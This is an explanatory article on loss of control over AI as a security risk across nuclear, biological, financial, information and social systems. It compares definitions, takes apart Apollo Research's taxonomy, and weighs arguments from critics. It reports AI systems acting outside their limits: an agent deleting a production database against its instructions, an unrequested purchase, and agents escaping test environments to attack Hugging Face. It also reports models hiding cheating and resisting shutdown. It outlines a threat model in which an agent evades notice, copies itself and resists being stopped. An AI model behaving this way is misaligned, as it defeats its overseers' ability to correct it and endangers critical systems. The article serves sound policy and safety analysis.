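# Loss of control over AI as a security risk across nuclear, biological, financial, information and social systems

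## What loss of control means and how a failure spreads

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when one or more AI systems act outside effective human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing, and recent gains in AI capability have revived it. Companies now sell agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone reviews it.

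Some researchers, company heads and governments regard loss of control over AI as a security risk because AI systems increasingly work in or near critical systems, such as power grids, payment networks and nuclear command, whose failure would seriously harm a whole society. They think an AI system outside human control could damage several of these systems at once, and that a failure in one country would endanger the rest. Others reply that people using AI tools are the greater danger, that control is lost gradually, that the scenarios are exaggerated, or that a country is safer staying ahead of its rivals than accepting shared rules. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because they define "loss of control" differently.

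### Four definitions

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by experts from over 30 countries and international bodies, limits the term "loss of control" to severe cases. In these cases, general-purpose AI systems, which can do a wide range of tasks, operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's definition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but very costly would count. The 2026 definition includes them.

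*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) kept the "no clear path" test but dropped the mention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. The 2025 version referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI". The 2026 version, which came out of a May 2026 conference with participants from 13 countries, refers only to "advanced AI systems", which is a lower bar, though a vague one.

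The least demanding definition is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The July 2025 Code is voluntary, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, but it helps companies meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote its definition: risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code then lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The definition applies whether or not people can regain control, and however capable the model is.

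*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. Of the four definitions, only this one includes harm. It leaves open whether people can regain control, which makes sense in a work on emergency response, since there would be little to plan for if they never could.

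These differences affect how real incidents are classified. Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database although its instructions forbade any change. Under a literal reading of the EU Code, this was a loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the system. Under the Safety Report's definition it was not, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues argue that the Code cannot be intended to cover such cases. Their first reason is that the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the supply chain. This argument seems right. Their second reason is that the scenarios in the research literature all describe far greater damage. This is weaker support, since scenario writers tend to pick dramatic cases.

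Writers also differ on how capable the system must be. Some of those whom Stix and colleagues surveyed tie loss of control to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". Bengio and colleagues list relevant abilities, including hiding behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans without help, and resisting attempts to regain control. They concede that experts do not agree on which combination is needed, or at what level.

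The definition of loss of control determines which incidents can count as evidence. If it requires superintelligence, no incident with a present-day system qualifies, however severe. A definition that requires only that a user could not reliably direct a model would include every disobedient agent, even in trivial cases. Neither definition helps much in judging a security risk. A more useful one is that people cannot readily stop or correct the system, whatever its level of intelligence. This includes cases where people regain control only after great effort or harm.

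Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control includes cases in which people passively cede it. Casper and Mindermann include these cases along with those in which AI systems actively undermine control. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind.

### Degrees of lost control

In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues base a taxonomy of loss of control on detailed scenarios that people have described, rather than on definitions alone. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Of those, 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost of the outcome.

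They compare the scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which requires stopping both the AI system and the process it has already set off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly defines control as lost when the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes.

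From this, Stix and colleagues derive three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. They use "loss of control" only for the last two. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples are the deleted database and a purchase that Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, made without asking when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of infrastructure, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI system resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as anything could be, and the main case is human extinction. The other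 four scenarios are in this category.

The vocabulary is useful. The graph that goes with it looks more exact than it is. Stix and colleagues place each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100, in units that they themselves call arbitrary, by converting its estimated cost in dollars:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is a score of 62, or about $1.4 billion. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71.

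Stix and colleagues got the $1.4 billion figure by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. The threshold comes from a 2011 American government risk assessment, which used it to classify cyberattacks on data as national-level events. The assessment used a lower threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A blackout that cost $500 million could therefore be a national-level event for the American government but only a deviation on Apollo's scale.

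A bigger problem with the axes is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, because they found persistence too hard to price separately. Every scenario therefore sits on the diagonal, and the graph shows only one measurement. They believe the two measures roughly coincide for these 12 cases, and they may be right, but severity and persistence can differ elsewhere. A market crash that reverses within the hour is severe but barely persistent, while a small program that keeps copying itself between computers might be a nuisance that nobody can get rid of.

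Stix and colleagues also deliberately leave out estimates of how likely these scenarios are. The number of scenarios in the middle band, eight, reflects what authors have chosen to write about in detail and is not a forecast.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Experts disagree about which capabilities would let an AI system escape control, so Apollo's advice focuses on three factors outside the system. Its deployment context is what people use it for and the setting it runs in. Its affordances are the resources and openings it can use to affect the world. Its permissions are what it is authorized to do with them.

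Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent in its control room to forecast demand. The forecasting task and the control room are the deployment context. A link between the agent's computer and the switching equipment is an affordance, and being allowed to send switching commands without asking an engineer is a permission. The company can withdraw the permission, cut the link, or keep AI agents out of the control room entirely, all without understanding how the agent works. Stix and colleagues recommend granting no more than the task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. They also want companies to check in advance whether a failure in the chosen setting could cause failures elsewhere.

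Bengio and colleagues give nearly the same list: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and what permissions it has. For instance, an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself to new machines, unlike a customer service chatbot.

These factors protect people only as long as people keep them steady, and loosening them can be profitable because an agent that must ask before each step is slower than one that doesn't have to. Apollo Research expects this pressure to lead eventually to a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction could be enough to cause loss of control.

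### Misuse and ordinary malfunction

When people use an AI system as a tool to cause harm, that is misuse rather than loss of control. Casper and Mindermann cite a 2025 case, reported by the AI company Anthropic, in which attackers used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. This was still misuse because, although the model may have done most of the work, it carried out the attacks for the people who started them.

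An ordinary malfunction is a failure that people can correct. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites misleading medical advice as an example in its summary of the Safety Report. The advice may seriously harm a patient who follows it, but the developer can still fix or withdraw the model, and the model does nothing to prevent that.

Loss of control differs from misuse in that nobody is effectively directing the system, and from ordinary malfunction in that people cannot readily stop it. An AI system that locks administrators out of infrastructure and then resists removal meets both conditions. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under malfunctions, but as a separate kind. The cause will often be misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. However, Stix and colleagues allow that a technical fault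 could have the same effect in a system with enough access and authority.

The categories can also overlap. Someone might order an AI system to evade all oversight, or might deliberately release an agent that nobody controls, a possibility that Casper and Mindermann take seriously. A person makes the decision, but the outcome is still a loss of control. Such a case gives some support both to the view that people are the real danger and to the view that AI systems are.

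### Five domains and three routes into them

The concern extends to five domains.

- In the nuclear domain the critical system is command and control: the people, procedures and equipment through which governments order, release or hold back nuclear weapons. It has to work when a leader gives a genuine order, and it must never work otherwise.
- In the biological domain what matters is that nobody makes or releases a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and that health services notice an outbreak early. Laboratories, hospitals and the companies that make DNA to order all have a part in this.
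- In the financial domain it is payments, bank deposits and the markets in which governments and firms borrow. People have to be able to pay and be sure of getting their money back.
- The information domain consists of the news media, online platforms and data feeds from which the public and officials learn what is going on. They need to be able to tell true reports from false ones in time to act.
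- The social domain consists of the institutions and habits of trust that let people decide and act together, such as elections, courts and public services.

Power grids and computer networks belong to no one domain, because all five rely on them.

An AI system could come to affect any of these by three routes. One is that people may give it authority. A bank lets an agent move money, or a ministry lets one sort incoming intelligence, and after a year without problems it is natural to give the agent a little more authority. The system needs no skill at breaking in, because developers and deployers integrate it themselves. Apollo Research warns that they may underestimate the risk or care more about short-term gains.

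The system may also gain access that nobody granted, for example by exploiting a software flaw or using a password it has found, so even a cautious organisation that has never deployed an AI agent is exposed. Whether the system gets in depends largely on how good it is at intrusion and how good the defenders are at keeping it out.

The remaining route is through people who already have the authority, whom an AI system might deceive, persuade or pay. A system with no connection to any laboratory could hire a technician who works in one, and a system with no connection to nuclear weapons could plant a false report that reaches a president's advisers. Stix and colleagues describe a version in which a future system manipulates a poorly informed user into granting it more permissions. The system would then have authority of its own, granted in the ordinary way, so the routes can overlap.

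Different routes to loss of control need different safeguards. Tight permissions limit the authority that people hand over, and good computer security keeps out intruders, but neither does much to stop an authorized official from acting on a lie. An assurance that no AI system controls nuclear weapons, even if true, therefore doesn't rule out an AI system deceiving the officials who do.

### Cascade and common cause

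If an AI system caused a failure in one of these domains, the others might be affected too, through either a cascade or a common cause. A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. For example, a power cut stops the pumps at a filling station, so the vans that refuel there make no deliveries, and by evening the shops are out of bread. A common cause is one fault or actor that makes several systems fail together, without any of them causing the others to fail. For example, thousands of organisations install the same faulty software update overnight, and in the morning an airline cannot check in passengers and a doctor's surgery cannot open its appointment book, although neither depends on the other.

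AI could cause either kind of failure. Somani and colleagues warn of something like a cascade, in which a critical failure of an advanced model could widely disrupt essential services and worsen existing weaknesses in other domains. A common cause is possible wherever many organisations rely on one model, because every copy has the same flaws. Some researchers worry about "correlated failures" among agents for similar reasons, though Bengio and colleagues report that the evidence is still limited. The common cause could also be an actor rather than a fault, such as a single AI system that attacked banks and hospitals at the same time.

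A cascade and a shared fault can look identical from the outside, because in both cases several things stop working in quick succession. But they need different remedies. A generator at the filling station would stop the cascade but would not help against the faulty update, for which the better protection would have been for the airline and the surgery to run different software. They also require different evidence. Showing that one AI system could reach five domains does not show that trouble in one of them would spread to the other four.

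A cascade raises another difficulty, related to the second part of persistence. Once the damage has spread beyond where it started, the AI system may no longer have any part in it. A pandemic, for example, would continue after someone switched off the computer that helped start it.

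## The case that loss of control threatens every domain at once

Some researchers and company heads think a single AI system outside human control could cause much more widespread harm than a faulty software update, because it could gain access to one system after another. A faulty update harms only the organisations that install it and the people who rely on them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

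The argument for this view has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems are becoming capable enough to carry out long and difficult tasks on their own.
2. Training does not reliably give them the aims that their developers intend.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, and impossible to pursue after a shutdown. A system that pursues an unintended aim would therefore tend to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
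4. The same general-purpose system can work in every domain.
5. Therefore, one loss of control could do harm in several domains and across borders.

### How well the premises hold up

The main evidence that AI systems will soon be able to act on their own is how fast they have improved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to *AI giants warn of "existential dangers"*, an Arabic-language report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he told the Security Council that another year or two of progress, perhaps less, might be enough to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in data centres. The past gains are much easier to check than the forecast. Writing code for engineers who review it also differs from running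 a long project that nobody reviews. In 2025, Stix and colleagues noted that experts seemed to agree that the systems of the time were not capable enough for loss of control to occur.

The premise about training rests on how developers make these models. They reward some outputs over others rather than writing aims into the model, so the model may learn to do whatever earns the reward instead of what the developers wanted. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests.

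There is now some evidence of this kind of failure. In a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic reported that models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways, even after training that looks harmless. In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that frontier models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes recognising when someone is testing them. Rudaw reports that the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control.

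This is the best supported of the four premises, partly because it requires only that training be unreliable. But cheating on a test doesn't establish that a model has a lasting unintended aim, or that it would pursue one for days or weeks through many obstacles. A system would probably have to do so to cause harm on the scale that Bengio describes.

The idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help achieve most aims is older than today's AI models. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

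This reasoning shows what would be useful to a system that has a lasting aim and can plan ahead, but a trained model may not behave that way. A model whose task ends in ten minutes gains little from renting extra computers. Developers could also train a system to accept correction, though this may not always work if training is unreliable. According to Rudaw, the UN panel found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. These cases show that the behaviour is possible, but they are too few to establish a general tendency.

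A single AI model can clearly have knowledge of every domain, since the same model can answer questions about both virology and bond markets. It is less clear that it can act in every domain, because it can't grow a virus without a laboratory or sell a bond without a trading account. People who believe loss of control threatens every domain can reply that some skills help to gain access in all of them. An AI system that is good at breaking into computers and deceiving people could use those skills against a bank or a hospital, just as a person can.

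If all four premises are true, one loss of control could do harm in several domains, but it doesn't follow that this is likely or that the harm would reach all five. The claim about borders is easier to defend because computer networks and pathogens both cross them, so a country with no AI industry of its own could still suffer.

### From the first departure to wide harm

The premises don't give the order of events. Most accounts of catastrophe from AI lack a step-by-step path from present systems to the harm, so Chin (2025) tries to supply one in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. The paper covers six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. For each, Chin identifies a hazard (a possible source of harm), the event that releases it and the consequence, then maps the chain of causes in an example scenario.

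For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin classes this risk as intentional and as coming from humans. It is a pathway for misuse because a malicious person uses the model. In a pathway for loss of control, an AI system would have to replace that person, and one would have to explain how everything the person did by hand would get done.

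A general threat model for loss of control has about six steps. Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to cut its computing costs.

The agent first departs from what the company wants, perhaps by turning off a security program because it uses a lot of computing power. This requires only permission to change settings and either a misaligned aim or a fault. Critics rarely deny that such departures happen, but are more likely to dispute how they are described, since an agent that takes its instructions too literally doesn't necessarily have any aim of its own.

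Next, nobody notices in time, perhaps because the agent hides what it did or because it works too fast for its overseers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days. Critics can answer that this is a monitoring problem and that companies know how to improve monitoring.

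The agent then gains resources that nobody meant it to have. It might find a customer's password and use it to run copies of itself on the customer's computers. Gaining resources takes either some skill at intrusion or money and a seller who does little to check buyers. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether a system would have to copy itself to escape control.

When the company finds out, it tries to stop the agent and fails. Only then have people lost control, in the sense that they cannot readily stop or correct the system. For that to happen, the agent would need copies that the company can't find or has no authority to delete, or it would need to make itself too damaging to remove. Critics reply, with good reason, that AI systems run on physical computers that people can disconnect, and that defenders have AI tools too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément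 Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had "defended ourselves with AI", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). That defence shows that an intrusion need not become a lasting loss of control, though it doesn't prove that defenders will always win.

After that, the agent has to reach a critical system. If one of the software company's customers processes card payments, the agent may already be close to one. A pathogen or a nuclear weapon is much further away, since someone has to do laboratory work or give a launch order. Reaching a critical system is probably the weakest step in the model. Its requirements differ by domain, so an agent's ability to break into a payment firm is only weak evidence that it could start a pandemic.

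Finally, the harm can spread, either because the agent attacks other systems or because the first failure causes more. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex and tightly connected systems, small faults can combine into disasters that nobody foresaw. Stix and colleagues treat similar features, great complexity and little time to respond, as signs that a use of AI is high-stakes. Critics can answer that many systems have backups and that people usually contain a failure before it spreads.

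All six steps have to succeed, so the whole sequence is less likely than any one of them. If each step had a 50 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the sequence would be completed 1 time in 64. If each had a 90 percent chance, it would be completed more than half the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities. But with many thousands of agents at work, the first departure would happen many times, and a 1 in 64 chance of the full sequence each time would be alarming.

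Together, the published scenarios cover most of the domains. Of the 12 that Stix and colleagues found concrete enough to estimate a cost for, four end in human extinction, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, two in engineered pandemics, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. One of the infrastructure scenarios, by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025), involves catastrophic failures across several critical sectors, which is close to the claim that everything could fail at once. But Stix and colleagues gave each scenario a single category based on its outcome, because most had several causes that could not be separated consistently. The list therefore shows that writers can imagine a loss of control in most domains, but it is not evidence that one failure would reach them all.

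### Apollo's "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues make an argument that does not depend on any one scenario. They expect society to enter the "state of vulnerability" described earlier, in which one malfunction could be enough to cause a loss of control. The term also covers a society whose AI systems don't yet have the access they would need to cause one but could get it for themselves.

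Stix and colleagues find it implausible that society will altogether avoid a state of vulnerability to loss of control, because they expect AI systems to keep getting more capable and companies and governments to have more and more to gain from using them in high-stakes settings.

They then consider two things that could turn this vulnerability into loss of control, misalignment and what they call a pure malfunction, which is a fault in a system whose aims are fine. They argue that even if researchers solved alignment completely, pure malfunctions might still happen occasionally, and nobody could guarantee in advance that they wouldn't. They conclude that most paths from the state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

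The word "eventually" matters a great deal here. If the chance of a loss of control is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance over a century is about 63 percent. With a risk of 0.1 percent a year, it is about 10 percent. In both cases it approaches certainty if one waits long enough. But suppose that the risk starts at 1 percent and safety work halves it every year. The chance that a loss of control *ever* happens is then only about 2 percent. (These figures are only illustrations.)

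So their conclusion follows only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. It might not fall fast enough, since each new generation of AI systems could bring new faults. But people do learn from accidents. Commercial flying became far safer over several decades even as the number of flights grew. That kind of learning requires failures that people survive, so it offers little reassurance about a first failure that nobody survives.

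The argument is also partly circular. By definition, society is in a state of vulnerability only if a malfunction or misalignment would be enough to cause a loss of control, so saying that one of these would then probably cause it adds little. The harder question is whether people will give AI systems that much access, or build systems able to take it. Stix and colleagues point to commercial and strategic pressure. That pressure is real, but people have some choice about where to give way to it. Even Stix and colleagues say that nobody should put AI in direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

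Pure malfunctions also seem less dangerous than misalignment. A system that breaks down has no particular reason to hide or resist repair. It could still do great harm if it worked very fast or had a lot of authority, as an agent that balances a national power grid might. But the harm would probably stay in one place unless every copy of the model had the same fault or the failure set off a cascade. If alignment were solved, loss of control would still be possible, but the argument for harm in every domain at once would be much weaker.

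Stix and colleagues also claim, more cautiously, that nobody can give a meaningful assurance in advance that loss of control won't happen. This is easier to accept than the claim that it very probably will, and it is enough to justify most of their recommendations. They want society to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" through close monitoring, technical limits on what AI systems can affect, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

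### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from China and Western countries have developed the argument jointly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023 and that Bengio and Russell helped convene. In their first statement, from Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the participants called for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

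In Beijing in March 2024, the participants were more specific and proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about what it can do. The list includes both conduct that would help a system escape control and some of the harms people fear. In Venice that September, the participants named loss of control alongside malicious use as a possible cause of catastrophe for all of humanity, and asked states to prepare together for emergencies.

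The Shanghai statement of 2025, which Stix and colleagues quote, defines loss of control as general-purpose AI no longer being under anyone's control and "posing catastrophic and existential risks". This makes loss of control catastrophic by definition, so the definition can't be evidence that escaped systems would cause catastrophes.

The signatures of scientists from rival countries are evidence that the concern is not just an American company's sales pitch. They are weaker evidence that most experts agree, since people who attend such meetings tend to be worried already. Bengio helped convene the Dialogues, so his testimony to the Security Council is not independent of them.

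### What Bengio, Amodei and Altman told the Security Council

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly. Stanciuc reports that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Bengio told the Council that in recent months AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said. He listed catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three major threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked states to agree on what counts as an AI incident, share incident reports, and promote technical ways of making AI safe by design.

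Amodei named two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Loss of control would occur if AI capabilities grew faster than developers' ability to control them. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he called managing AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today". He proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models and ways to check what frontier models can do and whether states keep their commitments.

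Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*. Xinhua reports that he also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. But he told the UN Security Council that some of what AI developers say sounds like "the plot of bad science-fiction movies", and he wanted a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*.

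All three men regard loss of control as a danger to the whole world, which is not quite the same as claiming that one failure would reach every domain. Amodei's clearest example of a threatened domain was biological weapons, which he discussed as a case of misuse. Bengio's evidence was about cyberattacks and cheating. Their testimony therefore bears more on the premises about capability and training than on the conclusion.

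Critics also question the speakers' motives. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, since a product that could endanger humanity must be powerful. He replied that independent experts have confirmed the behaviour. This is a good answer for past incidents, because outsiders can examine the records. It is less helpful for Amodei's forecast of a year or two, which nobody can check yet and which makes his company's product sound valuable.

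Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but said the problem was bigger than any one company. Governments did not agree on a response, and the United States opposed any global regulatory scheme.

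Delangue, whose company was attacked in July, drew a different lesson. He thinks the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against fear-based narratives and wanted wider use of open-source AI, which anyone can run and modify. Delangue has an interest here too, because Hugging Face hosts open models. His proposal would give more defenders good tools. It would also put capable models on many computers where their developers couldn't monitor them or switch them off, which is a serious drawback if Bengio is right about how such models can behave.

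## The case that AI mainly worsens dangers people already pose

Delangue's concern about attackers and defenders is part of a wider view that the main danger lies in what people do with AI. People who hold this view accept that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but they expect one to begin when somebody misuses an AI system, or when a company or government rushes an unreliable one into work where mistakes could do serious harm. In their view, AI makes old dangers faster, larger and more entangled, but people and institutions still make the most important decisions.

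One argument for this view is that people can already misuse AI systems, while perhaps no existing system can permanently escape human control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found in February that the systems of the time couldn't make humanity lose control. That was five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the finding is weaker evidence about the newest models.

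### Catastrophes short of extinction

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave an early statement of this view in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They argued that public debate had split between present harms, such as biased software, and human extinction, and that the dangers in between got too little attention.

They classify crises by how well states can respond. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and at first the state can't manage it. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Their examples of possible AI catastrophes are faster production of biological weapons, a financial meltdown caused by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons that starts in an AI-enabled command system. The first is misuse, while the other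 two involve people putting AI into a system that couldn't tolerate its mistakes.

Drexel and Withers think four things will shape these risks: new AI capabilities, technical failures, how organisations fit AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which companies develop it, including competitive pressure. They list loss of control as one technical failure among several. They think these problems are most dangerous in combination. For example, a faulty trading model may do little harm while experienced staff check its orders, but it could do much more if the firm had dismissed them to keep up with a rival.

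Some of Drexel and Withers's judgements are out of date. In 2024 they wrote that AI did not yet directly change catastrophic risk in any one domain to a significant degree, at least not in obvious ways. By the end of 2025, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models already did so in biology. Drexel and Withers also thought AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because its government was accelerating AI development, had mismanaged past crises and censored news of accidents. Censorship is a good reason to expect a slow response, but a freer press doesn't prevent the initial failure, as the attack on Hugging Face by an American company's AI agents showed.

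### The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945, and it has worked on nuclear and biological dangers for decades. Its *Converging Risks* (2026) came out of an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work. More than 300 people attended the project's meetings on how AI affects biosecurity, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and the armed forces. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises one of these, a July 2025 roundtable with participants from universities, industry and government. Such meetings are a good way to collect informed opinion from people in different fields who seldom meet, but they can't measure how likely any of the dangers are.

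The main finding was that AI risk comes from the interaction between capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure in which people use them, rather than from one domain or one kind of actor. Angela Kellett similarly writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks.

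To analyse these changes, the Federation of American Scientists uses a formula common in national security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might cause harm, what they intend and what they can do. Vulnerability is any weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. AI may increase all three, and because the formula multiplies them, moderate increases in each can raise the risk a lot. If each rose by an illustrative 50%, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large. In a cyberattack, for example, AI tools can speed up finding a target and writing code to exploit its flaws. The victim's staff may be vulnerable to deceptive messages that AI has tailored to each of them, and the damage may spread to other organisations that rely on the victim's network.

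The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short guide for policymakers, makes the stronger claim that most failures will come from how people build models into real systems, rather than from the models alone. There are good reasons to expect this. A model may solve a hard coding problem and then fail at a very similar one, so success in a trial is a poor guide to daily use. People also tend to trust a system too much once it is usually right. The guide adds that a human in the loop helps only if that person can exercise judgement, which is hardly possible for someone approving an alert every few seconds.

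But the claim is about where most failures will come from, and a few rare failures could still cause most of the harm. A hospital may have a hundred small accidents with badly integrated software for every serious case of an agent that resists shutdown, and that one case could do more harm than the hundred accidents combined.

The Federation of American Scientists doesn't rule out loss of control. *Converging Risks* describes three views of AI: that it is largely hype, that it is a powerful but normal technology which institutions will absorb over decades, and that it may become an autonomous power. The analysis relies mainly on the second and third. It also acknowledges that weak oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability that could let the system become a threat in its own right. One failure would then increase two of the formula's factors at once, and an analyst who had counted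 only people as threats would underestimate the risk.

The recommendations consist of a foundation and five pillars. The foundation is a government with enough expertise to judge AI companies' claims for itself. The pillars are:

1. better testing, and early warning of dangerous capabilities;
2. secure models, controls on who can use them, and reporting of incidents;
3. independent review and meaningful human control wherever institutions use AI for high-risk work;
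4. policies that give defenders an advantage over attackers;
5. resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover.

The Federation of American Scientists wants policies that remain useful even if its forecasts are wrong, and most of these measures would. Good backups help a hospital whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system. Controls on who can use a model are less broadly useful because they don't protect against a model that escapes from its own developer.

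### RAND's test of human extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tested the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three started out sceptical. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would have refuted it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

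The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways AI might bring about nuclear war, the first danger the RAND team examined. A government might give AI a part in its nuclear decisions. An AI system might deceive leaders with disinformation about an adversary or false technical signals. Or it might take control of nuclear systems without authorisation. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. It concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Humanity is too dispersed for the explosions to hit everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

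The researchers found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 8,000 survivors would require killing 99.9999 percent. The researchers thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably get close to complete lethality. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to find and kill them too. The researchers couldn't determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but they couldn't rule it out.

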